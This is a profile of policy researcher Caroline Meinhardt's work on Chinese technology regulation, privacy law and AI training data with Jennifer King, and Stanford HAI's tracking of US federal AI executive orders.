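# Caroline Meinhardt on China's AI governance and foundation-model policy

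## Her career and her reading of China's technology rules, 2020 to 2023

Caroline Meinhardt is a policy researcher who studies how governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI). She began as an analyst of Chinese technology and industrial policy and now manages policy research at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). She studied Chinese at Cambridge and was a visiting student at Peking University. Her first job in the field was in Beijing at APCO Worldwide, a public affairs consultancy, where she helped multinational clients deal with Chinese regulation. She then moved to Berlin to join the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank. Her staff profile there, *Caroline Meinhardt*, lists industrial policy and global supply chains as her subjects.

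She was also a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. She came to Stanford for a master's degree in International Policy, class of 2023, and worked for the Stanford Internet Observatory and HAI while studying, according to Stanford FSI's page *Caroline Meinhardt*. In May 2026, Stanford University's page *Caroline Meinhardt* still listed her as Policy Research Manager. By November 2026, her HAI page, also titled *Caroline Meinhardt*, listed her as Senior Policy Research Manager.

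Much of her work at HAI concerns foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some are open-weight, meaning anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. She and four co-authors surveyed China's open-weight models in December 2025. Her earlier work was mostly about data and industry, and the institution most central to it is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and data. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, limits what companies may do with personal data. European readers tend to compare it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. She later wrote a white paper on privacy law with Jennifer King.

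### The MERICS briefings

At MERICS, Meinhardt co-wrote issues of the *China Industries Briefing*, a monthly round-up of Chinese industrial policy for European readers. Each issue covers five developments, most of them new policy documents. The authors name the document, the agency behind it and the date, summarise the contents under "At a glance", and give their opinion under "MERICS comment". The comment usually explains the government's motive, then the likely effect on foreign, especially European, companies. Individual items carry no byline, so their judgements belong jointly to Meinhardt and her co-authors. She was one of two authors in December 2020 and one of three in June 2021. Brown and Sebastian (2021) wrote the July 2021 issue without her.

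The December 2020 issue of *China Industries Briefing* opened with antitrust. On 10 November the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, had published draft guidelines to stop internet platforms from selling at inflated or below-cost prices, barring brands that also sold on a rival site, and making customers buy bundles or hand over data. Holzmann and Meinhardt (2020) thought the concerns about unfair competition and consumer protection were legitimate, but they also thought the Communist Party was reasserting control over private companies that it feared had outgrown its reach. A week before the draft appeared, regulators had abruptly suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the financial technology company, after years of treating the digital sector gently to help domestic firms grow. Holzmann and Meinhardt wrote that European firms might benefit from the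 clean-up if the authorities applied the rules fairly to foreigners, which was "not necessarily a given".

Timing alone is weak evidence of a motive, and the guidelines also had an ordinary legislative explanation, since they followed a revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law earlier that year. But later events fit Holzmann and Meinhardt's reading well. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang recounts that four financial regulators issued draft rules on microlending on 2 November 2020, Ant's sale stopped the next day, and the antitrust draft came about a week later. In her account, officials in banking, data security, education and other fields took these events as a cue to act against large technology firms. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) places a $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba and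 a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi in the same campaign. Holzmann and Meinhardt got the direction right with only three weeks of events to go on, though their short comment did not anticipate a campaign on that scale.

The June 2021 issue covered the second draft of the PIPL, which the standing committee of China's legislature had released on 29 April. The new draft extended to private data use by big technology companies, which would have to set up independent bodies to supervise how they handled personal information. Users would get a choice about personalised advertising. Anyone who passed personal information stored in China to a foreign authority without permission could be fined up to 1 million yuan.

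Brown, Meinhardt and Sebastian (2021), in *China Industries Briefing*, judged that the Chinese regime largely mirrored the GDPR in aiming to let people know more about how others use their data and have more control over it. Among the differences, they noted that China had no independent data protection authority and that officials had left "personal information" and "important data" loosely defined in some sectors, so foreign companies could not be sure how the law would be applied. The draft law put some limits on the government's own use of personal information but mainly targeted commercial use. Existing rules already required foreign firms to store data locally. The three writers expected that these rules, combined with the new restrictions on handing data to foreign authorities, could push more European companies into keeping separate Chinese and European data pools.

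The car-data rules in the same issue are an example from a single industry. Modern cars record their drivers, their passengers and whatever is in the street, and the CAC's draft of 12 May 2021 covered all of this data. Manufacturers, repairers and ride-hailing companies could collect data only for managing the vehicle and for driving safety. They had to get the customer's consent before every drive and delete customer data on request. Where consent was hard to obtain, as with a pedestrian caught on camera, they had to anonymise or delete the recording. They also had to store personal information and "important data", such as exterior video or anything from near a military zone, in China, and needed government approval to send either abroad.

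Brown and colleagues welcomed the draft as a step towards protecting users in a booming, lightly regulated industry. They also thought that a major purpose was to keep data gathered by foreign carmakers from leaving China. The Chinese military's earlier ban on Tesla cars in its compounds supported this reading. Tesla, which had just opened a data centre in China, praised the draft. The burden would fall mainly on foreign companies that wanted to pool anonymised data at headquarters and now faced conflicting Chinese and foreign laws.

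An analyst can learn from a draft what a regulator says it wants and which duties companies would carry if nothing changed. The wording gives little help in predicting how often officials will inspect, whom they will punish or which clauses will survive the comment period. The briefings partly make up for this by citing actual events, such as the Tesla ban or a recent round of action by the CAC and the industry ministry against corporate data violations. Their claims are also hedged where such evidence was missing. But each document gets only about a page, written within weeks of its release, which leaves little opportunity to check what happened afterwards.

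Holzmann and Meinhardt were also wary of patent counts. In November 2020, two bodies affiliated with the industry ministry reported that applicants had filed 694,000 AI patents in China, 101,734 of them in the first ten months of that year, up 56 percent from the same months of 2019. Baidu led with 9,364 applications, 2,682 of which had led to patents. Holzmann and Meinhardt accepted that China led the world in AI filings but denied that this made it the leader in AI. They wrote that quality lagged and that China was much stronger in applications such as computer vision and autonomous vehicles than in fundamental research.

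Two years later, ChatGPT gave their warning about patents some support. According to Singer and Sheehan, many in the party had come to believe that China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, but the chatbot's abilities showed that it had fallen behind. DeepSeek-R1 put Chinese developers at the global frontier in early 2025, but that does not count against the warning, which was about what patents measure and was not a forecast.

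### Europe's dependence on China

Meinhardt wrote some of her MERICS pieces alone, including *China bets on 'new infrastructure'* (2020). In it, she explained Beijing's plan to help the economy recover from the pandemic by investing in 5G networks, data centres, AI and charging stations, and pointed out that China had been building digital infrastructure for years. That August, MERICS quoted her on the Shenzhen stock exchange's new listing rules in *Xi signals unshaken commitment to state's role in Chinese economy*. She said the government was giving Chinese technology companies a "safe haven" at home in case American exchanges expelled them, and that warnings of a bubble were growing louder.

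Meinhardt made her most developed argument of the period in *Safe interdependence*, the second chapter of a September 2020 MERICS paper on Europe's China policy. Early that year, factory closures in China had left European manufacturers short of components, and then left Europe short of medical supplies as COVID-19 arrived. Meinhardt thought politicians were drawing too broad a lesson when they called for production to move out of China. Interdependence means that each side relies on the other for goods or technology, so each has both leverage and exposure. She wanted to know which side had the leverage and which was exposed in each sector.

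She found little to fear in overall trade. In 2018, EU member states on average sent nearly two thirds of their exports to one another and 2.4 percent to China. Even Germany, supposedly the most exposed, sent 59 percent to the single market and 7.1 percent to China. China also needed European semiconductor equipment and specialised machinery, and would probably need them more as Washington tightened its export controls. She suggested that Europe seemed dependent on China because a number of large corporations, including German carmakers, had heavy sales there. Beijing had threatened to shut such companies out but had rarely done so.

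The dangerous dependencies were narrower, and most involved imports. About 90 percent of the active ingredients for Europe's generic medicines came from China and India, and India itself bought 70 percent of its ingredients from China. China supplied 80 to 90 percent of the world's active ingredients for antibiotics. In 2018, half of the EU's imported protective equipment came from China, as did 71 percent of its imported face masks and similar gear. Europe imported all its rare earths, most of them from China. Chinese companies dominated every stage of lithium-ion battery production, from refining to the finished cell. They made 61 percent of the cells, while Europe made about 3 percent. A shortage in one of these supply chains could endanger public health or security, and Beijing could threaten to cause one.

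Dependence was more evenly balanced in telecommunications equipment. Huawei said that two thirds of the commercial 5G networks outside China used its gear. But it relied on the American firms Xilinx and Intel for key base-station chips and on a Taiwanese manufacturer for others, and US export controls increasingly threatened both sources. Meinhardt called Europe "less beholden to China than most think" because China had gaps of its own, often in basic research or manufacturing equipment, and Europe filled some of them.

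She recommended that the EU diversify by auditing its dependencies, agreeing on which goods are critical, and buying those from more than one supplier, relocating production in some cases. She also proposed bodies that would act as an "economic security council" and settle questions where technology, trade and security overlap. She dismissed complete self-sufficiency as unrealistic because supply chains are complicated and China is so good at manufacturing. Producing rare earths and drug ingredients requires large plants and causes severe pollution, and European companies were in no hurry to relocate production. She added that making everything in Europe would have replaced one single point of failure with another, since Chinese factories had reopened and kept goods flowing when European ones shut during the pandemic.

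The argument is strongest where it separates one kind of dependence from another, and weaker as reassurance. The finding that Europe is less beholden to China than people think relies heavily on export shares, which are a poor measure of China's leverage over a country that exports almost nothing to China and buys its antibiotics there. Beijing's past reluctance to carry out its threats is also only modestly reassuring, since the chapter describes Chinese coercion as increasing. Meinhardt says that diversification will take serious resources but doesn't estimate how many. She still held this position in 2026, when she and her co-authors made a similar case about governments that want control over their AI.

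### The draft rules on generative AI

Meinhardt was a master's student at Stanford when the CAC published draft measures for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or code) on 11 April 2023. DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* collects short comments from specialists, and hers is the last.

She read the draft as a privacy measure and "a clear signal" that Beijing was ready to crack down on the mass data collection behind generative AI. European and Canadian authorities were already investigating OpenAI's data practices, and she suggested that Chinese officials might want to avoid similar problems at home. The PIPL already required companies to give notice, get consent and collect only the data needed for a stated purpose. The draft added duties specific to generative AI. Providers would have to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity,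 and diversity" of their training data and get consent from people whose personal information it contained. They could not illegally store identifiable information that users typed into a chatbot, or share it with other users, and they would have to give users details of the training data.

Taken literally, these duties threatened the web scraping that developers everywhere rely on. Meinhardt doubted that companies could meet them all. For instance, a person could ask a provider to correct or remove personal information, and she could not see how a company would do that in its training data. She was unsure how strictly the authorities would or could enforce the rules. But regardless of their day-to-day enforcement, they would have "a powerful lever" for shutting down a service once they found a privacy violation.

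Her summary is slightly stricter than the text on the use of personal data. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling who wrote for the same forum, noted that a provider could use such data either with consent or by otherwise complying with Chinese law. The second route matters a good deal to anyone training a model on billions of web pages, because they cannot ask everyone for consent.

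Another contributor, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worried that the same clause on training data would make it hard for Chinese groups to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals. She also questioned a provision that made companies offering a model through a programming interface liable for everything their business customers did with it, and she wondered whether the rules would apply to research. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also a contributor, focused more on how the CAC worked. The draft covered almost the same ground as rules on "deep synthesis", China's term for deepfakes and similar media, that had taken effect three months before. Sheehan thought this overlap showed the weakness of writing a separate regulation for each application. He attributed the CAC's speed to its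 reuse of tools from earlier rules, above all a registry in which developers file details of their algorithms.

The final version came on 10 July 2023. Six other regulators joined the CAC in issuing it, and the word "interim" stayed in the title, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reported. Zhang describes the changes from the draft. The measures now covered only services open to the public, which exempted research and most business uses. Only services able to influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The requirement that output be truthful and training data accurate became a duty to take appropriate steps toward both. The final version dropped both a ban on profiling users and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content.

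Singer and Sheehan attribute the retreat to specific objections published by scholars, quiet lobbying by companies, particularly Baidu, and a weak economy, in which youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent in June. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures indicates rank in the Chinese system.

The July text largely dropped the crackdown on data collection that Meinhardt had seen in the April text. Toner's forecast had depended on the strict data clause, so it no longer applied, and the exemption for research settled her question about scope. Sheehan's account held up best, probably because it concerned the CAC's working methods, which the changes to the clauses did not affect. Meinhardt's doubts about feasibility also held up, since the softened clauses were among those that she and others had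 thought unworkable.

Zhang goes further and argues that the measures offer the Chinese public "little protective value". In her view, they mostly repeat existing law, and their main purpose is to signal to investors, officials and courts that Beijing wants the industry to grow. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and is one of their customers, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. Her argument is persuasive about the measures alone but less so about privacy in general, because the PIPL binds AI companies regardless of the measures, and its basic duties remained when the rewrite removed additional ones.

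Officials could also force products off the market. Zhang notes that Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders around the time the measures took effect in August 2023. But the enforcement that Singer and Sheehan describe mostly concerned speech. CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on how they answered politically sensitive questions. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which suggests that the registry did not greatly hinder entry to the market.

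Providers in 2026 must follow the PIPL, the interim measures and the older rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Since September 2025 they must also label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. China put off a comprehensive AI law and kept adding to these rules. According to Singer and Sheehan, the CAC has also led plans for a digital identity system that would give companies less information about their users and the government more. Brown, Meinhardt and Sebastian noticed the same imbalance in the PIPL draft in 2021, writing that its limits applied mainly to companies.

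## Her argument with Jennifer King about privacy law and AI

Ten months after her comment on the CAC's draft, Meinhardt returned to the problem of training data, this time in American and European law. She worked with Jennifer King, HAI's privacy and data policy fellow, who studies what the public understands about online privacy. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), they argued that existing laws would restrain AI developers somewhat but would not preserve people's privacy. Their main complaint was that these laws let companies collect data first and leave individuals to object afterwards.

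### Why notice and consent fails

King and Meinhardt trace the problem to the Fair Information Practices, principles that a US government committee drew up in the early 1970s. The committee assumed the state had good reason to keep records on its citizens, and wanted them to be able to see those records, correct them and stop officials from reusing them for other purposes. The principles did not include a right to refuse collection. Legislators later applied them to companies, and the GDPR, the PIPL and California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) all build on them.

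The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, endorsed a weaker version, known as notice and consent, in 1998. A company posts a privacy policy and may treat use of its service as agreement to whatever the policy describes, including selling the data. King and Meinhardt think this fails largely because people have data relationships with hundreds or even thousands of companies, some of which they have never heard of. People are also rarely able to negotiate or switch to a more private alternative.

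AI makes some old harms worse, such as profiling people for credit or jobs, and adds new ones. A model can memorise personal details from its training data and reproduce them for a stranger. It can infer things a person never disclosed, and people can use it to impersonate others. King and Meinhardt also predicted that demand for training data would give companies another reason to collect as much as possible.

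Some of the harm affects people whose data nobody collected. Suppose an employer's hiring system learns from past applicants to mark down people from a certain neighbourhood. Later applicants from there will be marked down even if they have never shared any data, and deleting their own records will not help. This is why King and Meinhardt want general limits on collection and use in addition to individual rights. They also argue that constant collection erodes people's expectation of privacy. That claim is harder to test, because the polls they cite show that Americans feel they have little control over their data, but not that AI is the cause.

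*Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) gives MegaFace as an example of the problem. Researchers at the University of Washington built this database of over 4 million facial images to train facial recognition systems, partly from old photos on the sharing site Flickr. In 2019, *New York Times* reporters traced pictures of young children in the database to the people who had posted them, many of them the children's parents, and found that none of these people knew about the database.

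These parents accepted Flickr's terms, but they never dealt with the researchers or with the companies that trained on their database, so notice and consent gave them no notice to read and no way to opt out. California law might not help them even if they found out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the CCPA excludes most publicly available information. The GDPR does cover such photos, but it lets companies process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". If a parent deleted a photo from Flickr, the copies would remain, as would any models trained on them.

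### Minimisation, purpose and the 2022 letter to the FTC

Two of the older privacy principles could in theory protect people. Data minimisation means collecting only the data that a purpose requires. Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose given when it was collected, unless the person agrees to a new one. A shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel should not also demand a date of birth, and it should not use the address to build a marketing profile.

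Training a general model is hard to reconcile with data minimisation and purpose limitation. Almost any text or image might help build a system meant to do almost anything, so minimisation excludes very little. Web scraping also collects material that people posted for other reasons. King and Meinhardt add that regulators have no agreed measure of how much data is too much and will struggle to act against all but the most blatant abuses. They want to keep both principles but make the rules more specific.

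They had already defended these principles when the FTC (2022) asked for comments on possible rules about commercial surveillance. King, Meinhardt and four others signed Stanford HAI's *Response to the Request for Comments on Trade Regulation Rule* (2022). The FTC had asked whether the two principles would "unduly hamper" automated decision-making, and the signatories objected that the question treated privacy and AI as a zero-sum choice. Companies in the EU had worked under both principles since 2018, and researchers in several studies had matched the performance of data-driven systems using less data. Developers could also drop variables that a model did not need, or train it on users' devices so that the raw data stayed there.

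The signatories acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. Researchers had developed many of the techniques in laboratories but had not tried them in real products. Any loss of accuracy was likely to hurt marginalised groups most, and auditors need some demographic data to detect discrimination. The letter therefore supports only the conclusion that the principles do not inevitably hold back AI.

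Its treatment of scraping has held up less well. To show that developers could do without their customers' private data, the signatories cited a speech recognition model that OpenAI had trained on data from across the web. OpenAI had avoided using its own customers' data by taking other people's. The signatories said they were not recommending widespread scraping, but they also wrote that the best-known large systems mostly did not use private, personal data. ChatGPT came out nine days later, and by 2024 personal data in web scrapes was one of King and Meinhardt's main concerns.

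The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) told the FTC that only Congress could create a truly national privacy law, given doubts about the agency's authority. King and Meinhardt later preferred legislation too, but because they thought it would be faster. They expected an FTC rule to take five years or longer.

### Making non-collection the default

The white paper's first proposal is to replace opt-out with opt-in. Every account would start on its strongest privacy setting, which users could loosen. Regulators would decide which uses of data a company may ask about and how specific the request must be, for example whether it can cover all AI training or only a single product. They would also police manipulative designs. Companies would bear most of the burden, since they would lose the data of everyone who refused or ignored the question.

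In the Flickr case, the site would have to ask the mother before using her photos for training or passing them on, and silence would count as a refusal. But this would not stop a stranger from copying a photo she had made public. The law would have to apply to scrapers as well as the site to protect her.

The obvious danger is consent fatigue. The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive led to the cookie banners that people click away on one website after another, and King and Meinhardt call these a prime example of how not to ask for consent. They would ask users less often and have software store the answer. Apple's iPhones, for instance, show a prompt when a user first opens an app, with a choice to allow or refuse tracking across other apps and websites. According to one source cited in the white paper, 70 percent of users refused. Global Privacy Control lets a browser send websites a signal not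 to sell the user's data, and California treats that signal as a valid opt-out.

The Apple figure is good evidence that people will use a clear choice when they get one. But it is about tracking, and people might choose differently about AI training, especially if refusing made a product worse.

Critics also say that opt-in would deprive AI developers of data. King and Meinhardt reply that it would not cripple the industry and that slower progress "may be a feature, not a bug". They add that careful selection can partly replace volume, and give two examples. TinyStories is a small synthetic dataset, written in words suitable for young children, that researchers used to train small models to write coherent English. Koala is a Berkeley chatbot whose creators found it competitive with ChatGPT after training it on carefully chosen data. Neither example strongly supports this claim, because writing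 simple stories is a narrow skill and Koala was adapted from LLaMA, which Meta had already trained on a huge amount of web text. Their reply about values is better, since some people would accept slower progress in exchange for more privacy.

### Governing the supply chain of training data

Most AI regulation before 2023 dealt with what systems produce. King and Meinhardt's second proposal is to also regulate the data that goes into them. Developers would have to document where their training data came from and whether any people it concerned had consented, and manage the data responsibly from creation to deletion. Governments might also extend the impact assessments that some privacy laws already require, so that companies examine a dataset's risks before building a product on it.

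MegaFace's creators would have had to record that the mother's photo came from Flickr and that she had not agreed to its use in facial recognition. Any company that downloaded the database would have known this, and a regulator could have checked. But the record would not have removed the photo, so the law would also need to use purpose limitation to bar developers from training on such material.

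Data is much harder to remove after a model has been trained on it. The white paper mentions "approximate deletion", a way to do this without retraining the model, but leaves open whether it is practical. Two years later, King and Saade are more pessimistic. They report that such methods have significant limitations and that the only certain way to remove data is to retrain the model without it, which is immensely expensive.

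Developers would pay for the record-keeping, and the expense would burden small ones most. King and Meinhardt are aware of this problem, and suggest that regulators test different forms of documentation with companies in supervised trials before making any compulsory. They also want public and private investment in ethically sourced datasets, because law alone cannot make such data competitive with free data. Such investment would help small developers a good deal, but a privacy law would not provide the money. Without it, strict consent rules could favour the largest platforms, which can ask their billions of users for consent.

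### Handing the negotiation to intermediaries

The third proposal is for people to manage their data through data intermediaries, organisations that hold a person's preferences and deal with companies on their behalf. An intermediary could be a trust, a cooperative, a business or a public body, and it could bargain for better terms by representing many people. The law would have to regulate intermediaries and require them to act in their users' interests, or they might become a new class of data brokers. Companies would pay for some data that they now take for free. King and Meinhardt do not settle who would pay to set up the intermediaries.

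The mother could tell her intermediary once that nobody may use her family's photos for facial recognition. A developer would have to go through the intermediary, which might refuse that use but license the same photos for medical research. This works less well for the other people in the pictures, who may have different preferences. King and Meinhardt also describe the individual as the "atomic unit" of this system, which fits awkwardly with their point elsewhere in the white paper that individual choices cannot prevent harm to groups.

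Consumers have shown little demand for such intermediaries so far. King and Meinhardt admit that most work on them was for exchanges between businesses. They note that Europeans still could not easily move their social media data to a competitor, even though the GDPR requires data portability, and they blame missing technical standards and a lack of support from policymakers. They point to two early efforts. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, is developing a standard for personal data stores, and Consumer Reports has an app that sends companies opt-out and deletion requests for its users. These examples show that the technology is feasible, but they don't show that many people want it. King published an article in favour of intermediaries in February 2022, before the letter to the FTC, so this proposal probably owes more to her than to Meinhardt.

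The case for all three proposals rests mainly on legal reasoning, which can establish quite a lot without measurements of harm. For example, a careful reading of the CCPA shows that it exempts most public information, and a single case like MegaFace shows that notice cannot protect people who never receive it. But a legislator cannot learn from either how many people are harmed, how badly, or whether opt-in would prevent enough harm to justify its drawbacks. The 2022 letter partly avoids this difficulty by treating unwanted collection as a harm in itself, though anyone who accepts this must still weigh that harm against the benefits of better AI.

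### Privacy law and chatbot data since 2024

Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when it took up the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill, in 2026. A House subcommittee first examined the bill on 3 June, as Roll Call reported in *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill would require companies to get opt-in consent for sensitive data, but people would have to opt out for other data. Companies would also have to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that businesses could collect whatever they liked by disclosing it in a policy that few people read. King and Meinhardt had made the same criticism of notice and consent.

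Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack wanted "a blatant opt-in" for sharing data, and Cliff Bentz wondered what real consent looks like online, since he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes".

The bill would also override related state laws. Twelve states had general privacy laws in 2023, and 22 had them by the time of the hearing. According to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses were struggling with the differences between these laws. Democrats replied that a single weak standard would take protections away. Frank Pallone cited California's system for deleting one's data from all data brokers in one step, which is among the closest things in US law to the automated choices that King and Meinhardt wanted. Global Privacy Control was more limited when they wrote, since it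 worked only in some browsers and covered only the sale of data and targeted advertising.

Opt-in consent has made more progress for children, as it had in 2024. In September 2026, a House subcommittee set aside a social media ban for children and advanced a bill on data consent instead, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

California has also tried something like the second proposal. Its Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. King and Saade report that these summaries have been short and vague, and they blame the lack of specific enforcement provisions. This early result is discouraging for transparency rules, though the law requires much less than King and Meinhardt proposed.

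The best evidence on what developers do with chat data comes from a study that King and other colleagues wrote without Meinhardt, which cites the white paper. They read 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, although Amazon's written policies did not mention this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft said that it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The study covers what companies disclose, so it cannot show how much personal data ends up in a model or whether anyone has been harmed as a result.

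Anthropic's policy change in September 2025 confirms King and Meinhardt's prediction about incentives. The company had trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in, but it switched to training on them unless the user opted out. Developers generally leave business customers' data out of training unless those customers agree to include it, which is the arrangement King and Meinhardt wanted for everyone.

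## Her tracking of US executive orders and her advice to federal agencies

While working with King on laws that Congress might pass, Meinhardt was also checking whether federal agencies were carrying out instructions they already had. Many of these came from an executive order, a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. One order can contain well over a hundred tasks, and agencies may finish or miss a task without the public hearing about it.

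Researchers at HAI and Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) had already developed a way to check implementation. In 2022 they split two executive orders and a statute from the first Trump administration into separate requirements, noted who had to meet each one and by when, and searched for public evidence that it had been met. They found "weak and inconsistent implementation", according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. For instance, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 order required.

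### Counting the requirements in the Biden order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Meinhardt and eight co-authors published a tracker of its requirements 17 days later and summarized it in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023). They counted 150 requirements and listed more than 50 federal bodies as the lead on at least one.

The total depends partly on judgement, because the order's numbering does not match its tasks. One clause directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to open a research computing pilot and other agencies to report what they could contribute, so Stanford HAI's tracker has two entries for it. Elsewhere, the researchers merged two clauses into one entry. They also counted instructions merely to "consider" doing something. Meinhardt and her co-authors warned that raw counts do not show big differences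 in scale, which applies to all the breakdowns that follow.

White House bodies led 25 requirements and the Commerce Department led 24. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, led nearly half of the White House requirements. Another 13 requirements applied to all agencies or to broad groups, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research.

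About two thirds of the requirements were in the sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. Hiring AI specialists into government accounted for 21, more than any other subject. Meinhardt and her co-authors took this as a sign that officials knew they lacked expertise, but also pointed out that federal hiring rules are so complicated that fixing them takes many separate actions. A high count can therefore reflect bureaucratic difficulty as much as political priority. Safety standards, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats together accounted for 23.

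Deadlines applied to 72 percent of the requirements. Nearly all of these fell within a year and almost a fifth within 90 days. In the safety section 90 percent of requirements had a deadline, compared with half in the sections on workers and privacy. The earlier research had found that agencies verifiably met requirements with deadlines much more often than those without. Meinhardt and her co-authors suggested that the administration might be hurrying because a new president could revoke the order.

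### From a clause to a verdict

The NSF's computing pilot shows how the tracker works. The executive order required the NSF's director to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power, data and models for researchers, within 90 days. The tracker lists the director as responsible and 28 January 2024 as the deadline. Three other columns record what the White House said, what the agency said and what outsiders could verify. The White House reported the launch in a fact sheet on 29 January. The NSF had announced it on 24 January, the pilot had a working website, and journalists had reported on the partners supporting it. The researchers marked the requirement "implemented".

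The White House fact sheet could not count as proof by itself, but an agency's own announcement could. This is a fairly low standard of independence. It works well when the task is to publish a report, which anyone can read, but less well when the task is done in private.

A more contentious requirement told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. The White House said this had been done, but the researchers marked it "in progress". The commerce secretary had said publicly that the department was collecting the information under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry. But the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and it would need to keep collecting and evaluating reports.

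They used a third verdict, "not verifiably implemented", when they found no conclusive evidence. The State Department, for example, had to consider updating a list of skills that affects how long some exchange visitors must spend in their home countries before they can return to the United States. The White House said the department had "evaluated steps" toward this, and the researchers found no other evidence. Officials can consider an update without leaving a public trace, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether they complied.

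The researchers were stricter about some requirements than others. The order asked for a guide to immigration options in several languages, and they marked this "in progress" partly because the website had no obvious way to switch languages. The order also required the Labor Department to publish principles for employers that covered at least the risk of AI displacing workers. The researchers marked this "implemented", even though they noted that the department's document did not mention job displacement. One of the tracker's best features is that the reasoning appears beside each verdict, so readers can spot such inconsistencies.

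### What the White House claimed after 90 and 180 days

On 29 January 2024 the White House reported that agencies had completed all the actions due within 90 days, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Meinhardt and six co-authors checked this claim in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). Of the 21 requirements due, they verified 11 as fully implemented, found 8 in progress and could not confirm the other 2.

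They combined the first two groups and reported a 90 percent success rate. This was generous, since the White House had claimed that all 21 were complete and they had confirmed only 11. HAI's later summary uses the stricter figure of 52 percent.

The fact sheet also listed ten requirements that had later deadlines or no deadline. The researchers verified four of these and found five in progress. They found early work on eight requirements that the fact sheet had left out, so the White House had understated progress in some places and overstated it in others.

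Meinhardt and her co-authors accepted that the Department of Homeland Security had withheld agencies' assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, since publishing them could have created a security risk. They thought the Transportation Department had less excuse. It had supposedly set up a working group and asked several advisory bodies for guidance on AI, but they found no specific information about either step beyond the fact sheet. The health department had told Congress about its new AI task force but had published little about the group's work. The tracker later listed the task force as implemented, based partly on HAI's own contacts with the department, which outsiders cannot check.

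By the 180-day mark, HAI could confirm that agencies had completed 49 (71 percent) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete. The improvement may be partly because many of the April 2024 deadlines were for reports and guidance, which are much easier to verify than internal meetings or reviews.

HAI credited its earlier research with some of the new openness. It had seen more agencies meet their obligations after the 2022 tracker appeared, and Congress had responded to the criticism with hearings and requests for updates. HAI's explanation is plausible, but AI had also become a far more prominent political issue after ChatGPT, so agencies had other reasons to report more.

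### Chief AI officers and their budgets

Meinhardt was the third of six authors on a broader study that Stanford carried out with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) looked at duties that applied across the government rather than tasks for one agency. A March 2024 OMB memo implementing part of Biden's order had given agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer. They had 180 days to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that they did not use the kinds of AI it covered.

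The researchers looked for chief AI officers as a member of the public might, using agency websites, the government's AI portal and search engines. By 20 October 2024 they had found them at 80 of 266 agencies, or 30 percent. But the 266 included many bureaus inside larger departments, and OMB had not made it entirely clear whether each bureau needed its own officer. Among parent agencies alone, the figure was 76 percent. All 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had named an officer, as had 9 of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Some agencies where the researchers found no officer had probably reported one to OMB but not to the public.

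Fifty-five agencies produced plans or statements, including all 24 major agencies (five of them late) and 6 of the 11 other large ones. Wang and colleagues compared this 86 percent response rate among large agencies with the 12 percent that had published plans under the 2019 order. The comparison somewhat exaggerates a real improvement, because the 2019 plans were about regulating AI, the 2024 plans were about agencies' own use of it, and the two groups of agencies were different. Across all parent agencies, the 2024 rate was 64 percent.

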